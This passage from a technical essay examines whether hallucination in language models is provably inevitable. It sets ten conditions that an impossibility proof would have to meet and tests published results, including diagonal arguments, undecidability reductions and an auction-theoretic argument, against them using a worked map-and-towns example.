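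Bengio and colleagues argue that the meaning of a factual statement also depends on its links to everything else, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. They propose testing whether a trained predictor's answers fit these links, and whether it distinguishes "x" from "someone claimed x" in subjects where it has seen mostly claims. These tests should expose a garbled reading of the factual form, but not a predictor that reports what the map shows, because the map is consistent in every language and never contradicts itself. To detect that, testers would have to withhold verified answers on a subject where most sources share the same mistake, and check whether the factual form still gives the right answer.

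## What would a proof of impossibility have to show?

An error in an old map misleads anyone who has read only the claims copied from it, whether the reader is a language model or a person. A proof that matching unverified text can't produce a truthful model has to show more than that. It should meet ten conditions, each with a short name:

- Truth: it defines truth independently of the text.
- Rules: it covers learning rules, not just one finished model.
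- Worlds: the worlds that share a text are ones a sensible person could take seriously.
- Abstention: the learner may decline to answer or give a probability.
- Bias: it states which inductive biases it excludes.
- Rate: it gives an error rate that doesn't vanish as the text grows.
- Output: it specifies whether it concerns sampled text, most probable answers or internal states.
- Checks: it still holds if the corpus contains some verified facts, measurements or computations that anyone can rerun.
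- Matching: the limit comes from matching the text, not from the text itself.
- People: it doesn't equally condemn people who learn from testimony, unless its author accepts that result.

### Truth, learning rules and worlds

A proof that counts a statement as false merely because the training text doesn't support it shows only that the model went beyond its text. In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in this way that no training data can prevent hallucination. They imagine a model stating that there are facts outside its training data. If the statement is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If it is true, they argue, nothing in the data can verify it, so they count it as a hallucination too. But the statement is true for any finite corpus, so their standard counts a true statement as a hallucination.

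A proof must also cover learning rules, because a different fact can lead to different text and therefore to a different model. Mason and Anand's first theorem does not cover them, because it assumes the same finished model in both worlds. They describe the result as a failure of identification that no amount of data from the same channel could fix. The data in that channel are the model's answers, but a learning rule receives the corpus, which may differ between the worlds.

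The worlds must be plausible, because anyone can invent a world in which a given learner fails. Wu and colleagues concede that their example of the chemistry and medicine models is pathological, and it does not meet this condition.

### What the learner may do

A learner that can't abstain has to guess, so a proof that forbids abstention may show only that guesses are sometimes wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates its impossibility theorem with the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Any sentence the model produces contradicts the request, and the paper also counts silence or refusal as a failure. But "I can't do that" would be a true and sensible reply. The example shows that no model can follow every instruction, not that it must state falsehoods.

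Similarly, a proof shouldn't count it as a failure that the honest predictor gave 40 dry towns a 94% probability of having a river. Those towns are the 6% that this probability allows to be dry.

A proof of impossibility has to account for inductive bias, which every learning rule has because examples alone never determine how to generalize. For example, a claim that no learner can beat chance at telling apart two worlds with the same text has to state that the worlds are equally likely. Otherwise, a learner biased toward the more likely world could beat chance.

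Evans and colleagues argue that a good imitator will repeat the falsehoods in its training text. Whether this argument works depends on the kind of output. It works for sampled text but not necessarily for the most probable answer, which may be right even when many writers are wrong. It also doesn't establish what the model's internal states contain.

### More text and a few facts

A proof of impossibility would have to show that models err at some minimum rate, and that this rate persists as the corpus grows. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that models err on infinitely many inputs, but this doesn't support its conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". A model that erred on every question longer than a million words and no others would make infinitely many errors, but almost nobody would encounter them. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives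 a minimum rate, but that rate may fall if a larger corpus repeats more of its facts.

A real corpus also contains survey results, instrument readings, and programs printed with their outputs. Such evidence rules out the fully reversed world, since visiting one town is enough to disprove it.

Gold's impossibility result is more robust. Suppose a reader visits ten towns and finds that all of them lie on a river. The set of all towns still fits what the reader found, and so does every finite set that includes those ten, so the adversary can use the same strategy as before. Karbasi and colleagues' problem of detecting hallucinations is equivalent to Gold's, so their result also holds after the ten visits.

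### Limits of matching and limits of the text

One way to separate these limits is to give the same text to two readers. The first is a model that matches the text perfectly and draws its answers at temperature τ = 1. The second reports the majority view of the sources. For the towns, their error rates are:

| Text | Sampling from a perfect match | Reporting the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One source, 80% accurate | 20% | 20% |
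| Five independent sources, each 80% accurate | 20% | 6% |
| Five sources reading a map that is right about 90% of towns | 26% | 15% |
| Very many sources reading that map | 26% | 10% |

With one source, a person who knew only this corpus would do no better than the model, so the error comes from the text. With five independent sources, the text contains enough information to avoid 14 of the 20 percentage points of error, so those 14 come from how the model answers. Lowering the temperature makes the same model report the majority view without further training, so even these 14 points don't come from the trained model alone.

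A model that perfectly matches the text can't lose information about the text's distribution, because its probabilities equal the text's frequencies. Someone with unlimited time could query the model for those probabilities and draw any inference the frequencies allow. A proof of impossibility for such a model must therefore either rely on a limit of the text or apply only to a particular way of reading the model's answers. Real models match the text imperfectly, so they can also lose information.

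Birthdays that are missing from the training text involve both limits. The ignorance comes from the text, since no reader can learn a date that the text doesn't contain or imply. But a reader can still say "I don't know", while training a model to match the text pushes it to guess.

### People who learn from testimony

People also learn most of what they know from others. Nobody remembers being born, so people learn their own birthdays from relatives and certificates. If a proof implied that a model couldn't learn a birthday from text because the model hadn't observed the birth, the proof would also imply that nobody knows their own birthday.

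Philosophers call this learning from testimony, and they disagree about what justifies it. David Hume argued in his 1748 essay on miracles that we should trust reports because we have observed that they usually agree with the facts. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He thought that without this trust, children could never learn enough to start checking anything.

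In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady objected that Hume's account is either too weak or circular. One person's observations cover far too few reports to support the trust we place in others. Humanity's shared observations cover many more, but we know most of them only through testimony.

Hume and Reid suggest two ways to rule out the reversed world. Hume's is to check some towns, and Reid's amounts to a prior that favours honest sources. Coady added a third argument, that we couldn't recognise a community's utterances as reports if they had no regular connection with the facts. An observer who found people writing "river" mostly about dry towns might conclude that the word meant "dry".

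Coady's argument doesn't transfer easily to language models, because his observer can see the towns as well as the sentences. A critic could build a proof on this difference, since people learn many words in the presence of the things those words describe. But the proof would then depend on the models' lack of perception, not on the lack of labels saying which statements are true. It would also have to explain why perception helps with facts people know only from testimony, such as a stranger's birthday.

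None of this helps with claims copied from the old map. A person who has read only those claims can't correct the map either, and it seems reasonable to accept that result.

### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no architecture, training method or dataset can eliminate hallucination. The paper defines a formal world by a function f that gives the only correct answer, f(s), to each question s. It defines a language model as any computable function from strings to strings, meaning that some program can calculate the model's answer to every question. The model trains on pairs of questions and correct answers, so the argument doesn't involve unverified text. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one question wrong.

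The proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. List every model at every stage of its training as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. This is possible for any set of models that a program can enumerate, which includes all current ones.
3. Put question s₀ to h₀, question s₁ to h₁, and so on.
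4. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer that model gave.
5. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to each question sᵢ differ from the answers of models h₀ through hᵢ, so every model makes infinitely many errors. Model h₃, for example, is wrong about s₃ and every later question. For a single model, the list of models contains only its stages of training, so every computable model hallucinates in some formal world.

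The proof is valid, but it relies on a truth chosen to contradict the models. Real facts, such as a mayor's birthday, don't depend on what any model outputs.

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is wrong unless f gives it as the correct answer. Xu and colleagues relax this in their discussion, where they say a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, it hallucinates in some formal world. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator that answers 152,643 to 1241 × 123 is wrong in a formal world where f gives another number. That world is impossible, because the product couldn't have been different.

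They also give examples that don't depend on an invented truth. One is the task of listing every string of length n made from two letters. There are 2ⁿ of them, or more than 10³⁰ when n is 100. All current models run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They therefore can't complete this task for every n. But a person couldn't complete it either, and a model could truthfully reply that the list is too long.

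Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't explain hallucinations about problems within a model's computing power. That excludes many ordinary factual errors, such as getting a mayor's birthday wrong, since a simple table could store the right answers. They also say that their general theorem doesn't apply if a model gets information about the truth from a source outside its training examples, such as a database. Their practical conclusion, which is narrower than the paper's title, is that models trained only on question-and-answer pairs will hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers.

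### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version, in which a single truth makes every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that some learning rule can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, whatever the truth is. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. For example, if inputs are numbered from zero and input i has probability (1/2)ⁱ⁺¹, then all the inputs from number 20 onwards have a combined probability of about one in a million.

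The learning rule memorises the answers it has seen and returns an empty string for any other question. For any fixed distribution of questions, some finite set of short questions accounts for nearly all the probability, so with enough training examples, nearly every question people are likely to ask will already have appeared with a correct answer.

The amount of data required can be enormous, as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge. If questions use only 27 characters and 99% of them are at most ten characters long, about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples would guarantee an error rate of roughly 2% by their formula. They also prove that no rule can do much better without further assumptions. The theorem does show that the diagonal argument can't explain why models make errors often, which must have more to do with their data and algorithms, but it isn't a practical remedy.

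Whether rare errors matter is a separate question. Suzuki and colleagues point out that information theory routinely treats errors of arbitrarily small probability as negligible, but they accept that the answer may depend on the application.

The theorem also assumes that every training answer is acceptable. The paper remarks, without proof, that the result should essentially still hold if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. This would allow for scattered mistakes in unverified text, but not for misconceptions that most writers share.

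### Predicting what a program will do

Banerjee and colleagues' other main argument is about whether a model can reliably retrieve a fact that is present in its data. They relate this to the problem of determining whether a program M accepts an input x, which is undecidable because no program can do it for every M and x. They represent a model as a program that should accept only the correct answer, and argue that a general test of whether a program does this would also solve the undecidable problem.

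The reduction as stated has a gap. A program that accepts every input accepts x but doesn't accept only x, so the test would answer no when the correct answer to the original problem is yes. This is easy to fix by building, from M and x, a new program that rejects every input except x, and on x does whatever M does. The new program accepts x and nothing else exactly when M accepts x.

Even after the repair, the theorem shows only that no single test can predict the behaviour of all programs. A particular program may still retrieve facts perfectly, as one that looks up names in a finite table does. A tester can learn what an ordinary language model will answer by running it with a token limit, which ensures that the run finishes.

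Banerjee and colleagues conclude that every stage of a model's work has a non-zero probability of hallucination. But a non-zero probability can still be negligible, and Suzuki and colleagues direct their objection at both this argument and Xu and colleagues' proof. Karpowicz objects in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) that Banerjee and colleagues' argument is mainly about the difficulty of exhaustive fact-checking, not how a model produces its answers.

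### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz's own argument treats a model's internal components as bidders that hold different pieces of knowledge and compete to influence the answer. He asks for four properties: components report what they know truthfully, every relevant one takes part, the answer makes the best use of the available knowledge, and the charges to the components add up to zero. He interprets the last property as the conservation of information. The proof uses a theorem about auctions by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont:

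1. If truthful reporting is to be each component's best choice and also lead to the best answer, the charges must follow a particular formula.
2. To keep every component willing to take part, each must pay what its presence costs the others.
3. If the components compete over the same facts, these costs add up to more than zero.
4. The charges therefore can't balance, so the four properties can't all hold.

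The theorem makes sense for bidders with their own interests. But ordinary training adjusts all of a network's components to lower a single loss, so it is unclear why the components would need payments to report truthfully or why those payments should balance.

Karpowicz gives two further versions, one for components that report probabilities and one for transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. A transformer adds up scores from its components and converts the totals into probabilities. In his accounting, the components' individual log losses add up to more than the log loss of the combined answer. He interprets the difference as excess confidence.

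The size of this difference depends on how one divides the model. Suppose the model's total scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, which gives the first token a probability of 88%. If two components each contribute scores of 1 and 0, their losses on the first token add up to 0.63 nats, which is 0.50 more than the combined answer's loss of 0.13. If one component instead contributes all of the score and the other contributes nothing, the difference is 0.69. Both divisions give the same output, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether that output is true.

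Karpowicz makes the same point about his measure. In an earlier version of the paper, he claimed that a trained model would always violate some aspect of a reasonable response. In the current version, he makes the results conditional and says that they don't prove any output false, since excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. He also distinguishes truth from support. A system can sometimes check whether an answer follows from approved evidence, but passing or failing that check doesn't establish whether the answer is true.

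Karpowicz's treatment of abstention is also a problem for anyone who takes his theorem as a limit on honesty, because an honest answer can fall short of his ideal. In one example, a model knows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. Karpowicz grants that saying exactly this is truthful and uses what the model knows, but he still counts it as a compromise because users may find it unsatisfying.

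### The results against the conditions

In the table, "yes" means a result meets a condition, and a dash means the condition doesn't apply. A result meets the last condition if it doesn't apply to people who learn from testimony, or if what it implies about them is easy to accept.

| Result | Truth | Rules | Worlds | Abstention | Bias | Rate | Output | Checks | Matching | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
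| Identical text, every fact reversed (with Le Cam's bound) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Identical text, shared errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Falsehood rate of a close match | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing facts (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
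| Fixed policy (Mason and Anand) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limited supervisor (Mason and Anand) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proper learners (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Identification, breadth and detection (Gold and successors) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
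| A constant share of false text (six worlds) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Diagonal proofs (Xu and colleagues and successors) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Incomplete data and undecidability (Banerjee and colleagues) | No | Partly | – | No | – | No | No | – | No | No |
| Internal auction (Karpowicz) | No | No | – | No | – | No | Yes | – | No | – |

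Three of the results come closest to meeting every condition. The result on missing facts fails only the condition on the rate, because the rate may shrink as the corpus grows. The argument from shared errors fails only the condition on matching, because it applies to any reader of the text. The bound on a close match meets every condition that applies to it but covers only text sampled from the model without a prompt. Combining this bound with the argument from shared errors gives the strongest theorem these results support for a corpus of any size.

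Suppose a text makes claims about many towns, and even a perfect reader who has used everything in it can't be more than 1 − e certain of any verdict on an unvisited town. Let f be the share of the text's sentences that are false, and suppose that more text of the same kind changes neither number. Then, for a corpus of any size:

- Whatever the learning rule, and however one reads the model's answers, on average at least a share e of its verdicts on unvisited towns are false. Abstaining reduces the number of false verdicts, but can't bring their share of all verdicts below e.
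- A model at distance d from the text, sampled without a prompt, states falsehoods at a rate of at least f − d.

The first part holds because the text is the model's only source of information about these towns. Each verdict the model gives is therefore false with probability at least e, averaged over the worlds that fit the text. The value of e depends on the prior, so anyone who uses the theorem must state and defend the prior. The second part is the earlier bound on the falsehood rate.

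Suppose surveys have established that the map is right about 90% of towns. Suppose also that river towns and dry towns are equally common, and that many sources read the map independently, each correctly 80% of the time. Then e is 10% and f is 26%. A model that matches the text perfectly and is sampled at temperature τ = 1 makes false statements 26% of the time, while no reader of the text can have an error rate below 10% on the unvisited towns. Of the model's 26 points of error, 16 are due to sampling from a matched model and 10 are due to the text.

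The theorem leaves open how large e is for the web, which depends on how often sources share errors that nothing else in the text reveals. It also doesn't determine how close a trained network can come to e through its most probable answers or its internal states. In the map example, taking the most probable answer from a model that matched the text perfectly would be enough to reach 10%. Where most sources are unreliable, a model would also have to identify the reliable ones, and the theorem neither rules this out nor shows that next-token training achieves it. The theorem also doesn't give an error rate for the particular questions people ask, because its second part averages over everything the model might write.
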